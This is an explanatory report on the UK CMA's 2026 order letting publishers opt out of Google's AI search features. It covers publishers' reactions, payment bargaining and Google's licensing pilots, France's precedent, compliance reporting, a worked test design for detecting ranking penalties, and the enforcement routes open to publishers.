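Publishers in the UK also want money for the use of their work. The order doesn't award them any, but it lets them withdraw from Google's AI search features, which the CMA hopes will push Google to pay some of them to stay. Most of the publishing groups that commented welcomed the order but wanted it to do more. By September Google was paying about 100 publishers for their contribution to AI answers, though it is unclear how much the order influenced this.

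### Reactions after 3 June

The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) welcomed the CMA's decision to adopt publishers' recommendations on fine-tuning and page-level control, but noted that the regulator had left out other key ones. In November, Abu-Fadel reported that the PPA's head of policy, Eilidh Wilson, was still unhappy with the single switch. Wilson said publishers had to leave "basically all these different features, or none of them".

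Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail, who led the News Media Association until May, was keener to use the control. He told a Press Gazette conference in London around the start of July that publishers "should be looking to exercise" their right to opt out. He also argued that the fair ranking requirement means a publisher's page should appear above the AI Overview when the page is the most relevant result. That seems too hopeful, because the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) covers the ranking of ordinary results, and it is doubtful whether it also governs where Google puts its own AI answer.

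On the same panel, Eugene Huang called the order "pretty historic" and said it would be a "travesty" if no publisher opted out. Huang advises Prorata, an AI company that promises to share its revenue with publishers, so he has an interest in publishers looking for alternatives to Google. Prorata also sponsored the panel, and the Daily Mail was an early investor in the company, as Tobitt disclosed. Josh Muncke of The Economist expected publishers to split, with some locking down their content to bring readers directly to their own products and others opening up to be found through AI. The opt-out is mainly useful to publishers that lock down their content.

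The British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders, saw "promising signs" but told its readers that the order did not apply to film, books, games, design or photography. The Council was mistaken about the order's scope, because a photographer or a games studio with a website also counts as a publisher.

The search industry was more sceptical. Search Engine World's *Google Gives Site Owners an AI Button, But Not a New Deal* called the control "the appearance of choice", because sites that opt out lose visibility, while those that stay in help to answer the searcher's question. It still advised owners to use the control selectively, by type of page. On 8 June, Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* questioned whether the right was usable without data on AI traffic. Google has since provided some of that data.

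Google has said it supports the CMA's goals of fairness and publisher choice, according to Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*. In February, Sulina Connal, who manages Google's news partnerships in Europe, had told publishers that an opt-out would be a "huge engineering project", PPC Land reports in *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge*. Google began testing an opt-out less than four months later.

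### What they had asked for beforehand

The BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and the News Media Association had set out their positions in responses to the January draft. In its final decision, the CMA recorded who had asked for what.

| Request before the order | Some of those who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control over fine-tuning for AI search features | BBC, DMG Media, Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, News Media Association, PPA | Added |
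| Page-level control, to help in negotiations | Financial Times, News Media Association | Moved into the binding text, but not due until March 2027 |
| A separate switch for each AI feature | DMG Media, PPA | Rejected |
| Less than six months for Google to comply | Financial Times, News Media Association | Rejected |
| Faster work on payment terms | DMG Media, the consumer group Which? | A promise of further measures "if needed" |

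The large publishers got most of the control they wanted but very little of what they wanted on payment. Impress, a press regulator whose members include many small independent publishers, had joined others in warning that publishers might feel unable to opt out of AI Overviews.

Technology trade groups mostly worried about the burden on Google. The Computer and Communications Industry Association told the CMA that it had overlooked possible harm to future innovation in Search. Chamber of Progress opposed a requirement for separate crawlers as disproportionate. Both groups commented before the final order, which dropped some of the planned compliance work and did not require separate crawlers.

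### How a right to leave could lead to payment

Before June 2026, publishers stood to lose so much by leaving Google's AI answers that few were likely to do it, and Google had little reason to pay them to stay. The order reduces that loss, so a publisher can now ask for money and threaten to withdraw its content. Google should agree if it would rather pay than lose the content.

Economists often model this kind of negotiation by assuming that the two sides share the gains from a deal equally. Suppose that if a publisher left, it would lose L pounds a month and Google would lose G pounds a month. If Google instead pays the publisher p pounds to stay, the publisher is better off by L + p than if it had left, and Google is better off by G − p. Setting these equal gives:

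p = (G − L) ÷ 2

Google pays only if it has more to lose than the publisher does. These invented figures use two sites from earlier examples:

| Site | Site's monthly loss if it leaves (L) | Google's monthly loss (G) | Monthly payment (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of old vegetable varieties, before the order | £5,000 | £2,000 | None |
| The same records, after the order | £400 | £2,000 | £800 |
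| Gardening site, after the order | £100 | £10 | None |

The order helps the owner of the vegetable records by cutting the cost of leaving from £5,000 to £400, but it does not make the records more valuable to Google. Leaving also becomes cheaper for the gardening site, which still gets nothing because Google can easily replace it.

The formula favours publishers because it assumes that a site would leave if the talks failed. The owner of the vegetable records would lose £400 a month by leaving, so she might stay even without payment, and Google may guess this. Her threat to leave is more believable if she has already withdrawn one directory, or if she expects to negotiate with Google for years and wants a reputation for following through.

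The CMA expected finer controls to let more publishers use the opt-out and to give Google a stronger reason to offer them something in return. A newspaper could, for example, withdraw its exclusive investigations, which Google would find hard to replace, and leave in the pages that bring it the most visitors from AI answers.

Some evidence suggests that Google treats publishers' permission as a commercial matter. In an internal presentation released by the US Department of Justice, Google staff considered how publishers might opt out of an early version of its AI answers. They recommended not telling publishers that the nosnippet tag kept their work out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetization". It is unclear from the slide who would earn the money.

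Google has also publicly endorsed a version of the bargaining argument. In a June policy paper on AI regulation in the United States, it wrote that controls over training "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate" (quoted in Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*). But it added that deals for specialised, non-public content were the most likely to last. Most publishers are trying to sell it pages that anyone can read.

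### Why the threat may be weak

Some critics of the order told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent, and searchers rely on them so much, that publishers can't afford to opt out. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) made a similar argument in an academic journal two months before the order.

This objection is probably too strong for AI Overviews alone. Links inside them produced only about 8% of clicks in the American experiment described earlier, so many publishers could survive without those visits. But publishers could lose more by opting out as AI answers take over more of Search. The single switch adds to the potential loss because, as David Buttle of the publisher coalition SPUR pointed out, a publisher that objects only to AI Overviews also has to consider what it might lose in Discover.

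The other objection, that Google can replace almost any single publisher, is harder to answer. The CMA relied on this point when it argued that the order would not make AI answers much worse. If substitutes are so easy to find, most publishers have little to bargain with. The CMA's two positions are compatible only if a minority of publishers are hard to replace. In that case, the order should bring money to that minority, not to publishers in general.

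Publishers could make themselves harder to replace by acting together, but each has a reason to stay in while the others leave. SPUR is a limited step towards cooperation. It has more than 30 members, including the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph and Sky News, and is developing a standard for how AI companies report their use of publishers' work. That would help members set a price, but it doesn't commit them to withdraw anything. Huang mentioned reports that OpenAI wanted to sign only the two leading publishers in each market. If Google did the same, the remaining publishers would find it even harder to threaten a joint exit.

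### What Google already pays for

Google has several programmes that pay publishers. Erickson describes all four programmes below in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, but he does not use the name "AI contribution pilot" or give the pilot's size.

| Programme | Who takes part | What Google pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Extended News Previews | More than 5,500 European publications | Showing press content in Search, including in AI search features |
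| Google News Showcase | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries | Articles that publishers select for display in Google's news products |
| News AI pilot | More than 200 publications worldwide | Wider rights to content, special delivery methods and experiments with AI features |
| AI contribution pilot | About 100 publishers | Content that contributes significantly to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini |

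The Financial Times also announced a licensing deal with Google in February 2026, while the CMA was still consulting.

The AI contribution pilot is the closest to what the CMA had in mind, because Google pays for the use of content in answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026) explain in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participating publishers see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console, but not how Google calculated it. Google decides whether a page has contributed enough to earn anything. The pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, and it extends well beyond news. Publishers can leave at any time. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked more like legal cover for Google than a serious payment.

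Google's payments to publishers vary widely. *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* (Keys, 2026) reports that at least one large publication has earned more than $1 million, smaller ones have earned around $50,000 to $60,000 since joining, and a few receive well under $1,000 a month. These figures come from The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, which relied on people familiar with the tests. If one publisher had earned $1 million and the other 99 had earned $55,000 each, the total would be about $6.4 million, or less than 0.01% of Google's annual revenue. The real total could be much higher or lower.

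The pilot also undermines Google's argument to the CMA that it is hard to tell which sources make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google now pays publishers when it judges that their content has contributed "significantly", so it evidently has some way of estimating this. An estimate good enough for voluntary payments may still be too rough for a legal duty.

None of this shows that the order caused the payments. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) announced updated partnerships with news publishers in December 2025, more than a month before the CMA published its draft. Google also pays publishers in countries where the order gives them few rights, and it faces lawsuits and a European investigation over the same use of content.

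### The report that new deals rule out an opt-out

On 8 July Tobitt reported in Press Gazette that publishers might have to choose between Google's new deals and the opt-out. The line below her headline states that new Google deals "mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing", but in the article she writes more cautiously that Google has "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews.

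If staying in is only a condition of payment, a publisher can opt out whenever it is willing to give up the money, whereas a contract that forbids opting out would bind it until the contract ends. The body of the article supports the first reading, but Tobitt does not quote a contract, name a publisher that received the threat or specify which pilot it concerned.

It was probably the News AI pilot. Less than two weeks earlier, The Information had reported that Google was taking a tough line in its talks over that programme, whose first partners included The Washington Post and the Guardian. Google offers participants promotion in AI-written article overviews in Google News and in Gemini. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* summarises what it wanted in return, citing The Information's unnamed source:

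- Publishers who joined would give Google broad rights over their content, which could include using it to train AI models.
- Publishers who declined would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for having their articles featured in Google News, because Google planned to end that programme.

In the reply that PYMNTS quotes, a Google spokesperson did not address these terms and said only that the company was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed. The pilot has continued to grow, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

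### Is this what the CMA intended?

If the bargaining argument is right, Google will pay publishers to stay in its AI search features. The owner of our gardening site, for example, might accept £50 a month for the use of her pages in AI Overviews, though she probably couldn't keep the money after withdrawing them. The CMA's interpretative notes let Google negotiate with publishers over how they use the controls, and the regulator plans to treat any deals as a possible sign that Google has become more willing to pay.

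The reported terms of the News AI pilot are more troubling, because they involve money that publishers already receive for something else. Suppose a newspaper gets £100,000 a year for its articles in Google News. Google ends that programme and offers the same sum under a new one, on condition that the newspaper stays in AI answers and allows training. The newspaper would have to either give up both choices the order gave it, for no extra money, or lose the £100,000 a year.

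In law, that may not be a penalty for opting out, even if it feels like one. Google has no obligation to keep an old programme going, and could have closed it without replacing it. The ban on penalties in paragraph 9 applies to general search, so it may not cover a fee for articles in Google News. A publisher would have a better case if Google kept paying the old fee to sites that stayed in AI answers and withdrew it only from those that left. The publisher could then argue that Google was seeking to prevent it from using the control.

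The timing also favoured Google, because publishers who negotiated in the summer had no click figures or page-level control. They could not easily work out what their permission was worth or offer Google only part of their site.

The fairest test of a deal is probably what a publisher loses by refusing it. If the publisher loses only the payment for AI use, the deal is an ordinary sale, as the AI contribution pilot seems to be. If it also loses income it had before, Google is using an existing relationship to get round the choice that the CMA created. The News AI pilot comes close to that on the reported terms, but the evidence is one unnamed source and a second-hand report. Counting deals would not distinguish the two kinds, so the CMA will need to see the contracts.

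### What happened when France tried

France gave publishers a comparable right to refuse seven years earlier. In 2019 it became the first country to adopt the part of the EU's copyright directive that lets news publishers forbid the online use of their articles or charge for it. Google then announced that it would show snippets and images from French publishers only if they let it do so for free. Most agreed, because a link without a snippet or image attracts fewer readers.

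Google paid publishers only after the French competition authority stepped in. In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate with publishers in good faith, and in July 2021 it fined the company €500 million for failing to comply. Google then signed agreements with many publishers. In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking its commitments about the negotiations, partly because it had used publishers' content for its AI chatbot without telling them. The payments under Extended News Previews, which now go to thousands of publications across Europe, also grew out of the directive.

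The French experience largely supports Davies and Cohen's warning to the CMA about the directive. One important difference is that Google could penalise French publishers for refusing by removing snippets, which the UK order forbids. British publishers therefore have less to lose by refusing than French publishers did in 2019. But the order doesn't give them the legal claim to payment that French publishers had and the regulator could enforce.

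### Whether the CMA will require payment

The CMA can go further, because the Act allows it to require a designated firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms. If the firm broke such a requirement, the CMA could eventually ask both sides for a final offer on price and choose between them. Press Gazette's *Urgent bid lodged with UK regulator to stop Google AI Overviews* pointed to the power over fair terms in the summer of 2025, before the CMA had designated Google.

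The CMA decided to try the opt-out first. In a January 2026 blog post, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, it said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms. It did not say when the 12 months would begin, but if they run from the day the order came into force, they end in December 2027.

Google announced major changes to Search on 19 May, including more AI features. By June the CMA had said that, if needed, it would "bring forward work on further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value". Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, was more explicit in a letter on 13 July, telling Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee on communications, that the CMA was ready to begin "work on payment for content if needed".

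The CMA has apparently not announced any such work since, which is understandable because it has had almost no time to observe the order's results. Its main public step has been to explain the existing rules in two short guides, which PPA's *CMA publishes new guidance on Google search conduct requirements* summarised in August. It has not defined a "fair exchange of value" or specified the number or size of deals that would satisfy it.

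Even if the CMA soon changed its mind about payment, publishers would have to wait. Most of the current order took effect about ten months after the draft. On the same timetable, a payment rule proposed in June 2027, a year after the order, would take effect around April 2028. It would probably take longer, since the CMA would have to work out a fair price and Google would have much more reason to fight the rule.

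## Checking whether Google complies

Until the CMA decides whether to require payment, the order's benefit to publishers depends on whether Google obeys it. Google is mainly responsible for showing that it does, because the CMA expects designated firms to be able to demonstrate compliance. The CMA reviews Google's reports and can demand further evidence from Google and other organisations.

### What Google has to report

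Google must appoint a nominated officer to monitor its compliance, take responsibility for its reports, and tell the CMA about any problem as soon as practicable. In its *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued with the order on 3 June, the CMA expected Google to name the officer and produce a written plan within a month. The plan was to cover Google's internal policies, its technical checks on whether staff and systems follow them, and who oversees the work. The notice does not provide for the plan to be published.

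Regular reports follow:

| Period covered | Due | What is new in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 | Google's preparations and the position on the first day |
| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 | The first six months in force, including three months of page-level control |
| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028 | 3 July 2028 | The first full year |

After that, Google reports every year for as long as the order lasts, provided the CMA is generally satisfied with its compliance. The January report can't show much about how Google behaves under the order, because most of the order took effect only on the last day the report covers.

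Each report must cover:

- the scope, precision and technical basis of every control, and how Google told publishers about it;
- how Google checked that the controls work, for example through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make them fail;
- how many publishers use each control, or how many sites and pages they have applied it to;
- any AI features that Google has changed, developed or released, and how the controls apply to them;
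- the steps Google took to avoid acquiring opted-out content elsewhere and to avoid penalising sites;
- every version of its published explanations, and anything it left out as commercially sensitive;
- the figures it gives publishers, and its approach to crediting sources;
- concerns that outsiders raised about compliance, and how Google investigated and resolved them.

Google must also state how far it followed the CMA's interpretative notes and give the methods and results of any audits. The nominated officer must declare that they took reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate.

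The CMA will receive a confidential report with detailed figures, and expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version on its website. After each report arrives, the CMA will issue a further notice setting out what the public version must contain, so publication in January is not guaranteed. Publishers would probably be most interested in the number of sites that have opted out. The June notice requires Google to give the CMA some measure of this, but does not specify whether the public will see it.

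### The audit that publishers wanted

Cloudflare, DMG Media, the Financial Times, the News Media Association and others asked for an independent baseline audit, followed by continuing outside scrutiny. Several argued that the baseline audit would build publishers' confidence. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. It also objected to reporting every six months, and suggested that its internal processes and governance should be enough to show that it complies.

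In its final decision, the CMA sided with Google and did not require a baseline audit, but it kept the six-monthly reports for the first year. It thought the written plan and the reports made the audit unnecessary, and it wanted to limit the burden on Google. If it has concerns later, it can still commission a report from an outside expert, known as a "skilled person".

This is reasonable for duties whose results anyone can see, such as providing click figures. It is less convincing for the ban on penalties for opting out. An expert starting in 2028 can examine how Google ranks opted-out sites then, but will have to reconstruct how it ranked them before they opted out. Google's records may make that possible. The decision also fits poorly with the CMA's argument that separate crawlers would need as much monitoring as controls, because the first round of that monitoring will rely largely on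 Google's own account.

### Each duty in early December 2026

Google released its click figures and updated its guidance in the days around the deadline, but neither Google nor the CMA appears to have said publicly on 3 December whether Google complies. The CMA should eventually post any statement or new notice on its web page for the order, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

The table below is therefore an outside assessment. "Met" means that Google offers what the order requires, not that anyone has inspected its systems.

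| Duty and paragraph | What Google offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control over training and grounding outside Search (3a) | Google-Extended | Met |
| Control over training for AI search features (3b) | A help page that directs owners to Google-Extended; the technical documentation had not caught up by late November | Unknown |
| Control over grounding in AI search features, by directory (3b and 4a) | The opt-out control in Search Console | Met |
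| The same control, by page (4b) | Nothing yet; due 3 March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Keeping the controls up to date (5a) | A statement that it expects to add features to the opt-out control | Unknown |
| Not acquiring opted-out content elsewhere (5b) | Nothing an outsider can check | Unknown |
| Explaining how it uses content and what the controls do (6) | Guides and help pages, with an outdated description of Google-Extended | Partly met |
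| Figures on engagement (7) | Impressions, clicks, click-through rates and a label for UK clicks | Partly met |
| Crediting sources clearly and accurately (8a) | More links within answers, and previews of the linked sites | Unknown |
| Explaining attribution and factuality (8b) | A document published by 24 November | Met |
| Not penalising sites that opt out (9) | An assurance that opting out is not a ranking signal | Unknown |
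| Reporting to the CMA | First report due 3 January 2027 | Not yet due |

Two of these ratings could easily be different. Paragraph 7 is rated only partly met because Google defines an impression narrowly and sets a minimum amount of data, but the CMA might accept both. Paragraph 8b is rated met because Google's document covers the subjects the CMA listed, but publishers may reasonably think it isn't detailed enough.

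Most of the unknowns concern what happens inside Google's systems. The most important one for a site owner considering opting out is whether Google will then rank the site lower in ordinary search results. Outsiders can at least test for that.

### How to test for a ranking penalty

The one-directory test described earlier measures traffic, so it can't reliably detect a penalty. A site loses clicks when its links disappear from AI answers, even if its ordinary listings stay where they were. A test for a penalty has to record the position and appearance of those listings.

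Search Console's average position is not a reliable way to check whether opting out lowers a page's ranking, because it counts links in AI overviews as position one. If a page ranks sixth and also appears in an overview for half of its searches, opting out would worsen its average from 3.5 to 6 even though the page still ranks sixth.

Comparing two directories on one site has another weakness. If Google pushed down the whole site because one directory had opted out, both directories would fall together and the comparison would show nothing. It is safer to compare different sites, which a trade association could organise:

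1. Recruit 12 gardening sites and sort them into four sets of three. The sites in each set should be similar in size, subject and current rankings.
2. Choose 20 pages on each site and one search for each page before looking at any results.
3. Draw lots within each set. One site opts out at the start of week 5 (group A), one at the start of week 13 (group B), and one stays in (group C). None of them changes its Google-Extended setting.
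4. Run every search by hand once a week, signed out and from the UK. Record the page's place among the ordinary results, ignoring adverts and AI answers, and count any page outside the first 30 as 31st.
5. Note whether the listing has a snippet and an image, and keep a dated screenshot.
6. Opt the sites back in after week 20 and keep recording for at least another month.

Suppose Google releases a core update in weeks 13 and 14, just as group B leaves. The organisers leave out the two weeks after each opt-out, and get these invented average positions, where a higher number is worse:

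| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, opts out in week 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| B, opts out in week 13 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| C, stays in | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Between the first two periods, group A slipped by 0.6 places and the other groups by 0.1. The estimated effect of opting out is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 places. Between the second and third periods, group B slipped by 1.1 places. Groups A and C, which did not change their settings, slipped by 0.5, presumably because of the core update. The second estimate is therefore 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 places, and the average of the two estimates is 0.55 places.

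Without the other groups, the test's organisers would have blamed the opt-out for all of group B's fall. The staggered dates also help, because the first estimate comes from the weeks before the core update. If the update hit group B's sites unusually hard, it would inflate only the second estimate.

Drawing lots also lets the organisers check how easily chance could explain the result. The three sites in each set could have drawn their places in six ways, so there were 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible draws across the four sets. The organisers can keep the recorded positions unchanged, recalculate the average effect for each possible draw, and count how many produce 0.55 or more. If only 26 do, a result this large would occur about 2% of the time when opting out made no difference.

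Checking snippets takes less arithmetic. Under the CMA's notes, a site should not lose its snippets by opting out. If 78 of group A's 80 listings have a snippet before the opt-out and 77 have one afterwards, there is no sign of a penalty. If the number falls to 20 while the other groups keep theirs, that would be strong evidence of one.

Like the traffic test, a real version of this check should wait until the December core update is over. Later updates should be easier to plan around, because the fair ranking requirement makes Google give enough notice to postpone a group's opt-out.

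A test of this size could miss a small penalty, or one that Google applied only to large news publishers. Finding no drop would be some evidence that similar gardening sites can opt out without a penalty, but it would not show that Google complies in general.

### Why a measured drop would not prove a breach

The test can show that opting out caused a fall, but whether Google has broken the ban on penalties depends largely on its purpose. The fall could be an unintended effect of the kind the CMA accepts, for instance if the site attracts fewer links after leaving AI answers.

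No site in the test changed its Google-Extended setting, so Google can't offer the innocent explanation that its models had learned less about the sites that opted out.

The timing of a drop in listings can also indicate its cause. If listings fall within days of the opt-out and recover within days of its reversal, Google's systems are probably responding to the setting. A decline over several months is better explained by a loss of links or reputation. This evidence could make a complaint persuasive, but it is still circumstantial.

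A drop in ranking recorded after 17 December may carry more weight, because Google's motive doesn't matter under the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*. But the test still wouldn't show whether Google had taken the opt-out into account, since an indirect effect could produce the same positions. Finding that out requires examining what information the ranking systems use, which outsiders can't do.

### How to complain

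Publishers can email the CMA at searchsms@cma.gov.uk or go through their trade association, according to the CMA's guide. The order doesn't give them a special complaints process. A useful complaint would identify the paragraph of the order, the date and level of the opt-out, the exact searches, and what changed, with dated screenshots. One site's fall in ranking could have dozens of causes, so a trade association has an advantage in reporting a suspected ranking penalty because it can show whether the same thing happened to many sites.

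Complaining to Google is also worthwhile, because its next report to the CMA must cover compliance concerns that outsiders have raised and what Google did about them. If a publisher sends the same complaint to both Google and the CMA, the CMA can check whether Google's summary is fair.

The fair ranking requirement will add some narrower routes:

- Publishers will be able to give Google feedback when a significant ranking change harms, or may harm, a UK market in a way that doesn't reflect the change's stated purpose. If at least 50 different publishers do so within 30 business days of the change, Google must send the details to the CMA within another 15.
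- A site that has suffered a manual action, meaning a decision about that site and not the normal working of the ranking systems, will be able to ask Google to reconsider and get a substantive reply.
- A site that Google has manually excluded from its index will also have access to a separate way of settling the dispute.

A national trade body could easily meet the threshold of fifty publishers, but the owners of a few specialist sites would find it hard. The requirement also gives complainants some protection, because Google must not consider whether a publisher has exercised contractual or statutory rights against it when ranking ordinary results.

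### Information, investigations and orders

The CMA can try to settle a concern informally with the nominated officer. If that fails, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the CMA demand documents and data, and require Google to perform a specified test or demonstration. A test would be especially useful for a suspected ranking penalty, because the CMA could have Google rank the same pages twice, changing only the record of whether their owners had opted out. A difference in ranking would be much stronger evidence than anything a trade association could collect by hand. The CMA could also obtain a skilled person's report at Google's expense.

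The CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal conduct investigation. It then normally has six months to reach a finding, and must consider Google's representations before doing so. The Act lets the CMA choose its cases, so even a well-supported complaint doesn't guarantee an investigation.

The CMA can make an interim order while it investigates, for example to prevent significant damage to publishers. It can also accept binding commitments from Google and close the relevant part of the case without a finding.

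Google has a defence if the conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm. It would have to show, among other things, that the conduct was indispensable and proportionate to those benefits. For example, Google might find that its spam filter also pushed down many opted-out sites. Less spam benefits users, but the defence would fail if Google could achieve the same reduction without harming those sites.

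If the CMA finds a breach, it can order Google to end it, prevent it from happening again and deal with the damage it caused. It can also impose a fine. The Act sets these maximums:

| Failure, without a reasonable excuse | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Breaching the order, an enforcement order or a binding commitment | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Continuing to breach an enforcement order or a binding commitment | A further 5% of daily worldwide turnover for each day |
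| Failing to comply with a demand for information | 1% of worldwide turnover, and 5% of daily worldwide turnover for each day it continues |

The 10% limit applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, not just its UK search business, so it is about the same as the limit in the European Commission's competition case, roughly €35 billion. A fine of that size over one faulty control is very unlikely. For a company with Google's revenue, an order to change how Search works may matter more than a fine.

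### Court review and private claims

Google and anyone else with a sufficient interest can challenge the CMA's decisions in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. This might include a publisher unhappy with how the CMA closed a case. For most decisions, the tribunal applies judicial review principles. It considers whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and does not substitute its own view of the facts. Google can, however, appeal against fines on their merits.

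A publisher that loses money because of a breach can also sue Google for damages, or for an injunction to stop the conduct, without waiting for the CMA. But a publisher that sues before the CMA has found a breach has to prove the breach, which is hard when most of the evidence is inside Google. Once the CMA has found a breach and the finding can no longer be challenged, the court has to accept it, and the publisher needs to prove only that the breach caused its loss.

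Waiting is therefore cheaper for most sites. The test described above might suggest that the gardening site loses 200 clicks a month because of a penalty. At 5p of advertising income per click, the site would lose £120 a year, far less than a lawyer would cost. A national newspaper that lost several million visits could justify bringing its own claim.

### How the CMA will judge success

Google could obey every paragraph and the order could still fail to help publishers. The Act requires the CMA to keep both questions under review, along with whether to change or revoke the order. In its final decision, the CMA listed what it plans to monitor:

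| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Use of the controls | How many publishers use them, which kinds, and what stops the others |
| Understanding | Publishers' feedback on what they know about the controls and the data |
| Traffic | Impressions, clicks and referrals |
| Bargaining power | Deals that suggest Google has become more willing to pay |
| Attribution | Possibly how often AI answers include links and how many, or evidence of readers' trust |
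| Changes in technology | Developments such as AI agents, which could change how Google uses publishers' content |

Several of these measures are ambiguous by themselves. If few sites opt out, the owners of the rest may be happy with AI answers, afraid of losing visitors or unaware of the setting. The CMA plans to gather information from publishers as well as from Google, which should help it tell these reasons apart. The number of links is a poor measure of attribution, because an answer with ten links can credit the wrong pages. Checking a sample of answers claim by claim would be more informative.

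Traffic is the hardest to interpret. When Google released its click figures, it said its AI search features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", Schwartz reported. That total doesn't show whether websites are gaining or losing visitors, because it leaves out how many clicks the same searches would have produced without an AI answer. The CMA could ask Google to estimate this with a randomised experiment like the American one, repeated each year.

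Cloudflare, DMG Media and the News Media Association were among those who suggested what Google's reports should contain. The suggestions included trends in zero-click searches, where the searcher doesn't go on to visit any website. The reporting notice does not require Google to report these trends. The CMA can still demand the figures, and it would need them to tell whether a publisher is losing visitors to AI answers or to a competitor.
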